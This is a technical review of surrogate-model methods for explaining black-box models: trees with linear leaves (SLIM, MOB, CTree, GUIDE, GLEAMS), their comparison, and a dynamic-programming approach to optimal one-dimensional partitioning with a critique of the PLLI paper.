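The earliest tree with linear models that Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues know of dates from 1979 (*Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT*, 2023). The most popular one, M5, appeared in 1992. It first grows a tree with constant leaves, then puts linear models in the leaves. Raymaekers and colleagues object that M5 therefore chooses its cuts without regard to the linear models. On the product $x_1x_2$, its first cut would be arbitrary.

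LIME-SUP, the method of Hu and colleagues, scores each candidate cut by fitting the intended local model on both sides and adding the squared errors. The calculation for the product used this procedure. In their simulation, the eight linear leaves that did better than clustering were also far more faithful than a single linear formula, which had an R-squared of 0.27.

A second version of LIME-SUP fits the derivatives of $f$, which are its local slopes, instead of its outputs. If all the derivatives are constant in a region, $f$ is linear there, so a tree with constant leaves is enough. The derivatives of $x_1x_2$ are $x_2$ with respect to the first feature and $x_1$ with respect to the second. Cutting $x_1$ at 0 reduces the variance of the second derivative from 1/3 to 1/12 and leaves the first unchanged. So a tree with constant leaves finds the right cut when it fits the derivatives, even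 though no single cut would improve its fit to the outputs.

The derivatives can be hard to get. They can be calculated for a neural network with little computation, but the output of a random forest or of boosted trees has a slope of zero almost everywhere, with jumps in between. For such models, Hu and colleagues first fit a neural network to the outputs and differentiate that, so the tree explains an approximation of the model. In their simulation, the two versions were equally faithful. On the lending data, fitting the derivatives did slightly worse, with an R-squared of 0.73 against 0.75.

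K-LIME, the clustering method, uses the outputs of $f$ to choose the number of clusters, $K$, but not to draw their boundaries. For a given $K$, any two models trained on the same inputs would get the same regions. Hu and colleagues add that the clusters can change when the clustering algorithm starts from different points.

The successor to LIME-SUP is SLIM, from *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*. It tries every feature and every threshold from a list, typically a set of quantiles. With 100 features and 50 thresholds for each, a single node has 5,000 candidate cuts and needs 10,000 fitted models. SLIM makes this affordable by exploiting a property of least squares. To fit a linear model and compute its squared error, the algorithm needs only three sums over the data points in a region,

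$$\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \sum_i x_i\,f(x_i), \qquad \sum_i f(x_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of feature values for point $i$, with a 1 in front for the intercept. SLIM sorts the points into bins by the feature it is considering and computes the three sums once for each bin. For every threshold it adds up the bins on the left and on the right and solves two small systems of equations. It never goes through the individual points again. When there are far more points than features, this reduces the work by a factor of roughly the number of bins.

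SLIM also reports which features' effects a cut changed. In one simulation, the first cut split $x_1$ near 0, where several interactions in the true function switch on. The curve for $x_4$ accounted for 80 per cent of the change between the node's model and the models of its two halves, and the curve for $x_3$ accounted for 19 per cent. These percentages help show which features $x_1$ interacts with, because the cut alone does not reveal this.

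### Choosing the feature before the threshold

Trying every cut gives some features more chances than others. A yes-or-no feature offers one cut, while a feature with 1,000 distinct values offers 999. If neither feature is related to what remains to be explained, the best of the 999 cuts will still usually look better than the single cut. Because of this selection bias, a reader of the tree might conclude that the model relies on income when income merely had more thresholds to try. A selection rule is unbiased if it picks each of the $p$ features with probability $1/p$ when the outputs are independent of all of them.

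Herbinger and colleagues describe three algorithms that avoid the problem by first using a statistical test to choose which feature to cut, then looking for a threshold within that feature. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a pattern at least as strong arising by chance, which can be compared between features with many thresholds and features with few.

MOB (model-based recursive partitioning) tests whether one set of coefficients suits the whole node. In a linear model, every data point has a score for each coefficient, which is the residual (the output of $f$ minus the fitted value) multiplied by that coefficient's feature. The scores sum to zero over the whole node. MOB sorts the points by a candidate feature and computes the running total of the scores. If one set of coefficients suits the whole node, the total stays near zero. If the coefficients should differ between low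 and high values of the candidate feature, the total moves away from zero before returning to it.

At the root of the product example the fitted linear model is 0, so the residual is $x_1x_2$ and the score for the coefficient of $x_2$ is $x_1x_2^2$. After sorting by $x_1$, the scores are negative up to $x_1 = 0$ and positive beyond it. Averaged over the square, the running total at $x_1 = t$ is

$$\int_{-1}^{t} \frac{x}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\,dx = \frac{t^2-1}{12}.$$

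It falls to $-1/12$ at $t = 0$ and returns to zero at the right-hand edge. This pattern shows that the coefficient of $x_2$ changes with $x_1$, so the two features interact. MOB cuts on the feature with the smallest p-value and finds the threshold by trying every candidate.

CTree (conditional inference trees) can use the same scores but measures their association with each feature directly, which for a numerical feature amounts to a correlation. It also uses a test statistic to choose the threshold where the two sides differ most. According to earlier work that Herbinger and colleagues cite, CTree's test is better at detecting gradual changes in the coefficients, and MOB's is better at detecting abrupt ones.

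GUIDE keeps only the sign of each residual. It divides each feature into a few bands and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the proportion of positive residuals is the same in every band. This test misses the product $x_1x_2$ because half the residuals in every band of $x_1$ are positive and half are negative. GUIDE therefore also tests pairs of features. The sign of $x_1x_2$ is the same throughout each quarter of the square, so the test for the pair detects the interaction. If both features in the pair are numerical, GUIDE then tries a cut on each and keeps the cut that fits better.

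Hu and colleagues found that MOB's test did not always select the feature whose cut gave the lowest squared error. LIME-SUP therefore uses the test to shortlist the few highest-scoring features, then searches exhaustively among them.

### Evenly spread queries

GLEAMS, the method of Visani and colleagues, adapts MOB's running totals to points spread evenly over a box. For each feature, it sorts the points by that feature, keeps a running total of the scores for each coefficient, and sums the absolute values of these totals across coefficients at each point. It cuts where this sum is largest, so it chooses the feature and the threshold in one pass. For the product, the sum is $(1-t^2)/12$, which peaks at $t = 0$, the same cut as before.

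According to MOB's theory, the scores should be divided by an estimate of their spread, but Visani and colleagues skip this step because it made the cuts worse. Without it, the choice of cut can depend on the features' units, because each score contains a feature's value. Income in dollars produces scores a thousand times larger than income in thousands of dollars, unless the analyst rescales the features first.

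Besides its R-squared threshold of 0.95, GLEAMS has a minimum number of points per region, which is one more than the number of features, up to a limit of 20. A linear model has one coefficient per feature plus an intercept, so it can pass through all the points in a region that small, whatever $f$ does between them. A high R-squared there is therefore not evidence that the model approximates $f$ well.

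GLEAMS recovered the pieces of artificial models made of linear pieces on boxes, but its results on real data varied. Within each region, Visani and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the importance an explanation gives each feature and how much $f$ changes when that feature moves. For a neural network, GLEAMS averaged 0.77 on wine data, 0.01 on Parkinson's disease data and −0.19 on house prices. In the last two cases, a region's coefficients gave almost no indication of which features mattered there. SHAP scored 0.55 and 0.82 on the same two datasets.

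Visani and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of features in those datasets and expect more query points to help. But the number of points needed grows quickly with the number of features. Cutting each of ten features once produces 1,024 boxes, and putting 20 points in each would take more than 20,000 queries.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rules limit the depth of the tree or set a minimum number of points per leaf. Another rule requires each cut to achieve a minimum gain. MOB and CTree stop when no feature's p-value is below a chosen level $\alpha$, after correcting for the number of features tested.

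A significance level does little to limit the growth of a surrogate tree. It was designed for noisy data, where it keeps a tree from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The outputs of $f$ have no such noise, and the analyst can usually query more of them. With enough points, even a slight bend in $f$ becomes statistically significant, so the tree keeps splitting on bends too small to matter.

PILOT, the algorithm of Raymaekers and colleagues, uses a penalty instead. It is a method for ordinary prediction, but the rule would apply to a surrogate too. In each node PILOT compares several fits on one feature at a time, including a constant, a straight line and a cut with a constant on each side. It picks the one with the lowest value of

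$$n\log\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + v\log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of points in the node, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and $v$ measures the complexity of the fit. A constant has $v = 1$ and a cut with two constants has $v = 5$. To be worth making, such a cut must reduce the squared error by about 3 per cent in a node with 1,000 points and by about 27 per cent in a node with 50. Small nodes therefore need much stronger evidence. If the constant wins, PILOT stops in that node and doesn't prune afterwards.

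Stopping early saves computation but can miss a strong cut that lies beneath a weak one. Pruning avoids this by growing the tree first and removing cuts later. SLIM prunes using thresholds for R-squared and for the reduction in squared error. In one simulation, the black-box model was a set of boosted trees trained on a function without interactions. SLIM pruned its tree back to the root, and the single additive model that remained had an R-squared of 0.998. After interactions were added to the function, the full tree had 32 leaves and a test R-squared of 0.992. Pruning reduced the tree to 12 leaves and lowered its R-squared to 0.985. The mean squared gap rose by about 73%, from 0.071 to 0.123, but the reader has 20 fewer models to study.

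### SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree compared

Herbinger and colleagues compared the four algorithms as surrogates in 2023, with linear models in all the leaves. They simulated three kinds of data and trained two black-box models on each, XGBoost (a form of boosted trees) and a statistical model with the correct formula. They used 1,000 points for training and 500 for testing, and repeated everything 100 times. Trees could be at most six levels deep, with at least 50 training points in each leaf. To decide when to stop splitting, SLIM and GUIDE used a minimum gain, $\gamma$, while MOB and CTree used a significance level, $\alpha$.

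The smooth scenario contains the product from the running example, with two linear terms added:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3,$$

where all three features are uniform between −1 and 1. The results for XGBoost were as follows.

| Algorithm | Stopping rule | Mean number of leaves | Range | Test R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | $\gamma = 0.15$ | 2.31 | 2–6 | 0.963 |
| SLIM | $\gamma = 0.10$ | 7.33 | 2–14 | 0.981 |
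| SLIM | $\gamma = 0.05$ | 14.30 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
| GUIDE | $\gamma = 0.05$ | 14.15 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
| MOB | $\alpha = 0.001$ | 10.89 | 8–13 | 0.990 |
| MOB | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 12.86 | 11–15 | 0.991 |
| CTree | $\alpha = 0.001$ | 12.09 | 9–15 | 0.990 |
| CTree | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 14.09 | 11–17 | 0.990 |

At similar sizes, the four algorithms were about equally faithful. SLIM's R-squared of 0.963 with two leaves is less impressive than it looks, because a single linear formula would already reach 0.85. The function has a variance of 20/3, and the interaction accounts for only 1 of that. One cut removes three quarters of the interaction's variance, as in the running example, which raises the R-squared to 0.9625, almost exactly SLIM's result.

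The size of SLIM's trees depended heavily on $\gamma$. When the black box was the linear model, they averaged 2 leaves at $\gamma = 0.15$ and 12 at $\gamma = 0.10$. Herbinger and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a fraction of the error in the node above, but every good cut here removes three quarters of that error, so neither threshold should have stopped the tree. The sizes fit a rule that compares the gain of each cut with the gain of the cut before it. That ratio is 1/8 at every level, so a threshold of 0.15 would stop the tree after the first cut, while 0.10 would let it keep growing.

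Changing the significance level $\alpha$ hardly affected MOB and CTree. For the linear model, MOB averaged 15.78 leaves at all three levels that Herbinger and colleagues tried, so the significance test apparently never stopped the splitting. Four rounds of halving produce 16 leaves with about 62 training points each, and a fifth round would take them below the minimum of 50.

The categorical scenario has a yes-or-no feature, $x_3$, and abrupt changes instead of a smooth interaction. The slope of $x_2$ is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on whether $x_3$ is 0 or 1 and whether $x_1$ is above or below its mean. Four regions with linear models reproduce this function exactly, while a single linear model has an R-squared of only about 0.18. A first cut on $x_3$ removes four fifths of the single model's squared error, and cuts on $x_1$ remove the rest.

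SLIM and GUIDE made these cuts. With XGBoost as the black box and $\gamma$ at 0.05, they produced four leaves in every run. MOB and CTree tended to cut on $x_2$, the feature whose slope changes, instead of on the features that change it. Their trees needed many more leaves, varied strongly in size from run to run, and were less faithful to the black box. For the same number of leaves, MOB did better than CTree, which fits MOB's greater sensitivity to abrupt changes.

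In the mixed scenario, which combines smooth and categorical interactions, SLIM and GUIDE were slightly more faithful than MOB and CTree for a given number of leaves, because they cut more often on the two yes-or-no features. MOB and especially CTree cut almost only on the numerical features.

Herbinger and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm would find the same regions again in a new sample. They measured this with the Rand index, which compares two partitions of the same $n$ points by looking at every pair of points:

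$$\text{RI} = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs that share a region in both partitions, and $n_{00}$ is the number that are in different regions in both. Suppose one tree groups four applicants as {A, B} and {C, D}, and another as {A, B, C} and {D}. Both trees put A and B in the same region and D in a different one, so they match on three of the six pairs, and the index is 3/6, or 0.5.

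The index rises with the number of regions even when the two partitions are unrelated, because with many regions most pairs of points fall in different regions in both partitions. For two unrelated partitions into equal regions, its expected value is 0.5 with 2 regions and about 0.88 with 16. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compared only trees of the same size, using up to 4,950 pairs of runs.

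MOB and CTree were more stable in the mixed scenario. In the smooth scenario, they were more stable for XGBoost when the trees were small, but this advantage shrank as the trees grew and was absent for the linear model. So the algorithms that found the true subgroups better often drew the boundaries less consistently.

Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, particularly in data with many categorical features, and MOB and CTree for smooth interactions between numerical features. If the analyst knows in advance which features should define the regions and which should appear in the formulas, they recommend MOB, which was designed for this case. When interactions are smooth, they also advise comparing any tree with a single global model that has a few pairwise terms, since a tree needs many cuts to approximate a smooth surface. The evidence for this advice is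 narrow, because the test functions had three or four features and the researchers specified which interactions the black-box models should include. The methods might rank differently on a model trained on real data with dozens of correlated features.

### Newer comparisons and separate trees for each feature

*Interpreting Random Forests* is a much broader comparison, with 12 methods, 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets, though it covers only one kind of black-box model. For regression, SLIM reproduced the forest's predictions on test data best overall. This partly supports the 2023 result but is not a replication. In this study, MOB and CTree had constant leaves, while SLIM and GUIDE had linear ones, so SLIM's lead over MOB and CTree may come from its leaves rather than from how it chooses cuts.

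For classification, inTrees performed best overall. It builds rules from the forest's own trees, so it needs access to those trees, not only the forest's predictions. CTree and an ordinary CART tree fitted to the forest's predictions were useful alternatives. Some methods failed on certain datasets or exceeded the time limit, and SLIM's exhaustive search can be slow. In some cases a single linear formula did about as well as SLIM, and the study recommends the formula there because it is easier to read.

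All these algorithms grow one tree for all the features. If the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals depends on whether it is a working day, a shared tree splits the data into working and non-working days and then fits separate effects for all the other features too, including humidity, which doesn't interact with any other feature. The reader has to compare two humidity curves to find that they are the same.

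*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) grows a separate tree for each feature instead. It chooses the cuts by measuring how much the feature's effect varies across data points. For each data point, the method varies the feature while holding the others fixed, and records how the model's prediction changes as a curve. If the curves differ in shape, the feature interacts with at least one other feature. The method then cuts on the other features so that the curves within each region have similar shapes.

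For $x_1$ in the product, each case's curve is a straight line with slope $x_2$. The average squared distance of these lines from their mean is 1/9, and cutting $x_2$ at 0 reduces it to 1/36. Linear leaves give the same figures, although this method never fits a linear model.

An interaction between two features makes the curves of both vary, so both would get a tree even though one is enough. The method therefore adds trees one at a time and keeps each only if it raises the R-squared with respect to the black-box model by at least 0.01. On average, the result had about eight more curves than a plain additive model. Three features that each depend on a different yes-or-no condition need six curves here, whereas a shared tree would need eight regions with a full set of curves in each.

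The drawback is that an input belongs to a different region for each feature, instead of to one region with one formula. Overlaying these divisions can produce a very large number of small cells. The finished model is also a predictor rather than a surrogate, because the method uses the black box only to find the regions and then fits the curves to the original labels. On 24 datasets, it never did worse than a plain additive model. In a test, 25 people answered questions more accurately from its curves than from the heat maps that models with pairwise terms require.

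## How does dynamic programming find the best cuts along a single ordering?

Greedy splitting can miss the best division even with only six points. Suppose the outputs of $f$ along one feature are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and we want three constant pieces with the lowest total squared error. The best single cut comes after 3 and leaves two groups with a squared error of 2 each. A greedy algorithm keeps this cut and then splits one of the groups, for example into {1} and {2, 3}, for a total of 2.5. The best division is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, with a total of 1.5. It has no cut after 3, so an algorithm that never revises its first cut cannot find it.

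Trying every division would work here, because there are only ten ways to cut six points into three stretches. *Minimum Message Length Grouping of Ordered Data* (Fitzgibbon, Allison and Dowe, 2000) gives the number of ways to cut $n$ ordered points into $K$ stretches as $\binom{n-1}{K-1}$. For 1,000 points and ten stretches, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ divisions, and dynamic programming finds the best one with about 4.5 million comparisons.

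### The recursion

Let $G(i,j)$ be the loss of the best local model on points $i$ to $j$, and let $V(n,k)$ be the lowest total loss for the first $n$ points in $k$ stretches. Then

$$V(n,1) = G(1,n), \qquad V(n,k) = \min_{k-1 \le m < n} \big[\, V(m,k-1) + G(m+1,n) \,\big].$$

Here $m$ is the last point before the final stretch. The algorithm tries every position for the final cut and looks up the best way to divide everything before it.

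In the example, $G$ depends only on the length of the stretch. It is 0 for one point, 0.5 for two, 2 for three, 5 for four, 10 for five and 17.5 for all six. The algorithm fills in the table of $V(n,k)$ row by row:

| | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=4$ | $n=5$ | $n=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| $k=2$ | – | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| $k=3$ | – | – | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

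The entry for six points in three stretches is the smallest of four sums:

- $m=2$: $0 + 5 = 5$
- $m=3$: $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$
- $m=4$: $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$
- $m=5$: $2.5 + 0 = 2.5$

To recover the cuts, the algorithm stores the $m$ that gives the lowest loss for each entry and traces back from the last entry. For $V(6,3)$, the best $m$ is 4, so the final stretch is {5, 6}. For $V(4,2)$, it is 2, which gives {3, 4} and leaves {1, 2}. The greedy result is the sum at $m=3$. The last column also holds the lowest losses for one and two stretches, so a single run also finds the best cuts for fewer stretches.

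The recursion is exact because the loss on {5, 6} doesn't depend on where the earlier cuts fall. If the best division ends with {5, 6}, its cuts among the first four points must be the best possible for those four, since better cuts there would lower the total loss. Wang and Song (2011) use this argument in *Ckmeans.1d.dp* to justify their algorithm for grouping numbers.

The argument requires a total with one term per stretch, each depending only on the points in that stretch. Sums of squared or absolute errors qualify, with any local model and any weights on the points. The largest error also works if the recursion takes the larger of its two terms instead of their sum. The argument fails when a constraint links the models in different stretches. If the analyst wants the same coefficient for income in every region, or wants neighbouring lines to meet at the cut, the best model for the last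 stretch depends on the earlier ones, and the table doesn't hold enough information to find it.

### The cost of the table

The table has about $nK$ entries, and filling each one requires comparing up to $n$ positions for the cut. The total is about $n^2K$ steps if the values of $G$ are immediately available. Computing each $G$ from scratch takes up to $n$ more steps, which raises the total to the order of $n^3K$.

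For constant pieces and squared error, two running sums avoid the extra work. Write $y_i$ for the output of $f$ at point $i$, and let $S(j)$ be the sum of the first $j$ outputs and $Q(j)$ the sum of their squares. Then

$$G(i,j) = Q(j) - Q(i-1) - \frac{\big[S(j) - S(i-1)\big]^2}{j-i+1}.$$

For the outputs 3, 4, 5 and 6, the squares add up to 86 and the outputs to 18, so $G = 86 - 18^2/4 = 5$, as before. Computing each $G$ now takes a few operations regardless of the stretch's length, and the whole algorithm takes on the order of $n^2K$ steps. With 10,000 points and five pieces, this reduces $5 \times 10^{12}$ steps to $5 \times 10^8$. Wang and Song get the same reduction by updating the mean and the squared error each time the stretch grows by one point. For linear pieces, the three sums that SLIM computes for each bin can serve as running sums in the same way, though the algorithm must also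 solve a small system of equations for each stretch.

Constant pieces allow a further shortcut when the points are sorted by output, as in the example. When points with larger outputs are added on the right, the best starting point of the last stretch stays where it is or moves right, so an algorithm can skip most of the possible starting points. *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that takes about $nK$ steps once the points are sorted. It relies on the fact that the losses of two overlapping stretches never add up to more than the loss of their union plus the loss of their overlap.

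Linear pieces can violate this inequality. Take outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at feature values of 0, 5, 1 and 6. Fitting one line to the first three points and another to the last three gives a total squared error of 3.86. Fitting one line to all four points and another to the middle two gives a total of 3.12, because a line through two points has no error. The analyst should therefore check every position when the pieces are linear.

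### Sorting points by the model's output

A model with one feature gives its inputs a natural order, but a model with several does not. Ahuja and colleagues create one by sorting the points by the output of $f$. Their method is the piecewise local-linear interpreter, or PLLI. It cuts the range of outputs into $H$ intervals and divides the inputs in each interval into $W$ clusters, so the surrogate has $K = H \times W$ regions. It works in four steps:

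1. Query $f$ at $n$ points and sort them by output.
2. For every stretch of the sorted list, divide its points into $W$ clusters by their features, fit a linear model in each cluster, and add up the losses. The sum is $G(i,j)$.
3. Run the recursion to find the $H-1$ cuts with the lowest total loss.
4. Turn the cuts into thresholds on the output of $f$. A region consists of all inputs whose outputs fall in one interval and whose features are closest to the centre of one cluster.

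PLLI clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With 400 points there are about 80,000 stretches, so PLLI runs k-means about 80,000 times when $W$ is above 1. When $W = 1$, it skips the clustering and the result is an ordered partition. When $H = 1$, there is nothing to cut, and k-means alone determines the regions. Ahuja and colleagues choose between such settings by cross-validation, which compares them on points left out of the fit. The printed algorithm lacks a starting value for a single interval, so anyone implementing it has to add $V(n,1) = G(1,n)$.

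### The lowest loss on the sample and beyond it

Ahuja and colleagues prove four main propositions about PLLI. The first, Proposition 1, is that PLLI finds the lowest loss on the sample among all surrogates that cut the range of $f$ into $H$ intervals and divide each interval by k-means. The proof applies the argument for {5, 6} by induction on the number of points, then shows that tracing back produces regions with that loss. The proposition assumes linear local models and squared error, but the proof works for any loss.

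With $W = 1$, this guarantee means that no ordered partition of the sample with $K$ linear models can do better. With more clusters, it covers only the cuts between intervals. As in K-LIME, the clustering uses only the features, not $f$, so a different division of the same interval might suit linear models much better. K-means may even miss the best clusters by its own measure. Grønlund and colleagues note that finding them is NP-hard in two or more dimensions, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. PLLI also has to start k-means from the same random seed each time, because otherwise $G$ could change between runs for the same interval.

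Proposition 2 extends the guarantee from the sample to the weighting distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It assumes squared error, $W = 1$, and linear models with bounded coefficients. Let $\hat{g}$ be PLLI's surrogate and $g^*$ the surrogate of the same kind with the lowest expected loss. For any $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size beyond which

$$\big| R(f,\hat{g};\mathcal{D}) - R(f,g^*;\mathcal{D}) \big| \le \epsilon$$

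with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof rounds all the thresholds and coefficients to a fine grid, so that only a finite number of surrogates remain. A standard theorem then shows that in a large enough sample every one of them has nearly its true loss, so the best on the sample is nearly the best overall. The rounding itself barely changes the loss, provided that few inputs have outputs very close to a threshold.

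This result is stronger than the convergence theorem for greedy trees in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, which guarantees only that the tree approaches the one greedy splitting would grow with unlimited queries. But Ahuja and colleagues overstate it when they describe PLLI as learning the black-box function, because the proposition compares $\hat{g}$ with $g^*$, which may be far from $f$.

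They also don't calculate how large the sample must be. The theorem they rely on requires about $2\ln(2N/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ points to choose among $N$ surrogates. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the surrogate has four constant pieces. If each of its three thresholds and four constants is one of 101 grid values, there are up to $101^7$ surrogates. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the theorem requires about 29,000 points, and a mean squared error of 0.05 is large when the variance can't exceed 0.25. Far fewer points may be enough in practice, but the proposition gives little reason to think that a dataset of 500 is large enough.

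Ahuja and colleagues also assume that the outputs of $f$ have a continuous distribution, so that ties practically never occur. The random forests in their experiments don't satisfy this assumption, because a forest has only a finite number of possible outputs. The recursion may cut between two points with the same output, but no threshold on the output can separate them. Allowing cuts only between different outputs solves this problem. The convergence result probably still holds, since a finite number of outputs allows only a finite number of ordered partitions.

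Proposition 3 gives a running time of order $n^3K$ for constant pieces, squared error and $W=1$. Its proof counts up to $n$ steps for each value of $G$, but running sums remove that work, so the true running time is of order $n^2K$.

### Grouping numbers optimally

With constant pieces and squared error, the best partition of the sample into intervals of the output is as good as any other partition (Proposition 4). The loss doesn't use the features in this case, so the problem is to group the numbers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ into $K$ clusters, and PLLI finds the best grouping.

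The proof works by moving one point at a time between regions. Suppose one region has outputs 1, 2 and 6, with a mean of 3, and another has outputs 5 and 7, with a mean of 6. The regions overlap because the 6 in the first lies between the 5 and the 7 in the second. That 6 is closer to the second region's mean than to its own, and moving it there reduces the total squared error from 16 to 2.5 and puts the regions in order. Ahuja and colleagues show that such a move never raises the error, so repeating it turns any partition into an ordered one that is at least as good.

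They extend the result to other strictly convex losses, but only approximately and for large samples. A simpler argument gives an exact result for samples of any size, provided the loss grows with the size of the error. If we hold the $K$ constants fixed and assign every point to the nearest one, no point's loss can rise, and the resulting groups are intervals. Choosing the best constant for each group then cannot raise the total loss. This argument also covers absolute error.

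The result does not extend to linear pieces. For $f(x) = |x|$, with $x$ spread uniformly from $-1$ to $1$, two linear models with a cut at $x = 0$ reproduce the function exactly. But in an ordered partition, every region that contains $x$ also contains $-x$, so the rising and falling sides cancel and the best line in each region is flat. Since the outputs of $|x|$ are uniform from 0 to 1, this is the same problem as approximating a straight line with two constants, and the lowest mean squared error is again 1/48.

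The product $x_1x_2$ has the same problem, because its value doesn't change when both features change sign. With two ordered regions, R-squared can't exceed about 0.57, whereas a single greedy cut on either feature gave 0.75. Adding clusters solves the problem here. With $H = 2$ and $W = 2$, a threshold at an output of 0 and two clusters on each side produce the four quarters of the square, raising R-squared to 0.94.

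### Was this the first proof?

Walter Fisher proved in 1958 that the groups of one-dimensional data with the lowest squared error must be contiguous, which is the main point of Proposition 4. *Minimum Message Length Grouping of Ordered Data* credits him with a dynamic programming algorithm that runs in polynomial time. About sixty years after Fisher's proof, Ahuja and colleagues wrongly said that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to prove that a method can find the optimal clustering of such data.

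Soon afterwards, Bellman applied dynamic programming to line segments in *On the approximation of curves by line segments using dynamic programming* (1961). In *On the Approximation of Curves by Line Segments Using Dynamic Programming — II*, Bellman and Kotkin (1962) used the technique to approximate a continuous function on an interval by a finite number of segments. In today's terms, the result is a piecewise-linear surrogate for a model with one feature. They also suggested experiments with multidimensional problems, which the computers of the time could not easily handle.

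Later researchers kept rediscovering the solution. According to the package notes on RDocumentation, Bellman gave a general strategy for clustering a single variable in 1973, which takes on the order of $n^3K$ steps, the same as in Proposition 3. *Clustering of one-dimensional ordered data*, also from 1973, still searched by complete enumeration. Wang and Song published their algorithm of order $n^2K$ in 2011, and *Optimal interval clustering* (Nielsen, 2014) extended the approach to a wider family of losses. Grønlund and colleagues then pointed out that this work had overlooked a faster algorithm, which Xiaolin Wu had published in 1991 under the name quantization, though their references omit Fisher. *Decision Theory for the Archetype Discovery Problem* (2026) treats the exact solution as known and uses an algorithm from 1965, which runs in a fraction of a second.

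Wang and Song also compared the exact method, which needs only one run, with k-means on a single variable. They used 10,000 points with between 2 and 25 clusters, and restarted k-means from new random centres until its squared error was within a millionth of the optimum. The number of restarts grew steeply with the number of clusters and exceeded 750,000 in one case.

PLLI's contribution is therefore narrower than Ahuja and colleagues claim. They applied the recursion to the outputs of a black-box model, combined it with linear models in the feature space, and proved the convergence result.

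### The experiments

Ahuja and colleagues tested PLLI with four regions on their random forests for the valley, $(x_1+x_2)^2$, and for Boston house prices. They held back a fifth of each dataset (1,000 valley points and 506 Boston records) for testing. To see what the recursion adds, they also ran a version that puts equal numbers of points in each interval instead of optimising the cuts. The table gives the mean squared difference between each surrogate and the forest.

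| Surrogate | Valley | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | 5.75 | 16.79 |
| Tree with four constant leaves | 4.34 | 21.17 |
| One interval, four clusters | 0.69 | 8.80 |
| Four intervals, equal numbers | 1.19 | 5.76 |
| Four intervals, optimised | 0.54 | 3.40 |
| Two intervals with two clusters each, equal numbers | 0.18 | 5.83 |
| Two intervals with two clusters each, optimised | 0.18 | 6.40 |

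With four intervals, optimising the cuts reduced the gap by 55 per cent on the valley and by 41 per cent on Boston. With two intervals and two clusters in each, it made no difference on the valley and increased the gap on Boston. This increase is consistent with Proposition 1, which applies only to the sample used to choose the cuts. On that sample, the optimised cuts can't do worse than the equal division, because the equal division is one of the candidates that the recursion compares, but on new data they can. Each Boston region has about 100 training points for a formula with 14 coefficients, and the test set has about 100 houses, so a difference of 0.57 may well be chance.

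The third dataset has 20,640 records of California house prices. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the exact method would take three days, so they used an approximation that tries only every $\delta$-th position for each cut, where $\delta$ is a whole number. The approximation took 700 seconds. With four intervals, its gap was 0.076, compared with 0.084 for intervals with equal numbers of records. There is no exact result to compare it with, so the fidelity lost by approximating is unknown.

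The three-day running time is probably due more to the implementation than to the problem itself. There are about 200 million stretches, and with eight features, each requires solving nine equations. A compiled program that uses running sums could plausibly do that in minutes or hours.

### An unequal comparison with the tree

PLLI's win over the tree on the valley, 0.18 against 4.34, is less decisive than it looks because PLLI has to query $f$ to find an input's region, while the tree uses only the features. The region therefore gives PLLI a rounded version of the answer it is supposed to predict.

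A rounded answer is worth a great deal. Suppose the outputs of $f$ are uniform between 0 and 1. With $K$ equal intervals and a constant in each, the mean squared error is $1/(12K^2)$, and since the variance is $1/12$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}.$$

Four regions give an R-squared of 0.94. This holds for every $f$ with such outputs, even one that assigns each input a random number unrelated to its features. So a high R-squared for an ordered partition is weak evidence that the surrogate has captured how the model uses its features.

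The tree also had constant leaves, while PLLI had linear models. On the Boston data, even a single linear formula matched the forest more closely than the tree did. A fairer test would use a tree with linear leaves. It would also compare PLLI against constant models on the same output intervals, to show what the linear models add.

The row with one interval and four clusters is the most informative in the table because its regions depend only on the features. On Boston, these regions reduced the gap from 16.79 for the single formula to 8.80, and reducing it further to 3.40 required the output of $f$. On the valley, the clusters alone reached 0.69, so most of the improvement did not require querying the model.

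### Regions in several pieces

The clusters are there to separate the pieces of an interval, such as the two slopes of the valley. But the right number of clusters is not known in advance, and it can differ between intervals. The lowest outputs of the valley form one strip along the bottom, while higher outputs form two. Ahuja and colleagues use the same $W$ everywhere and leave the general case to future work. The recursion could handle it with a small change. If $k$ counts regions instead of intervals, and $G_w(i,j)$ is the loss of a stretch divided into $w$ clusters, then

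$$V(n,k) = \min_{m,\,w} \big[\, V(m,k-w) + G_w(m+1,n) \,\big],$$

with $V(n,k)$ equal to $G_k(1,n)$ when a single interval holds all the regions. This takes up to $K$ times as many comparisons, and the analyst would no longer have to choose $H$ and $W$ separately.

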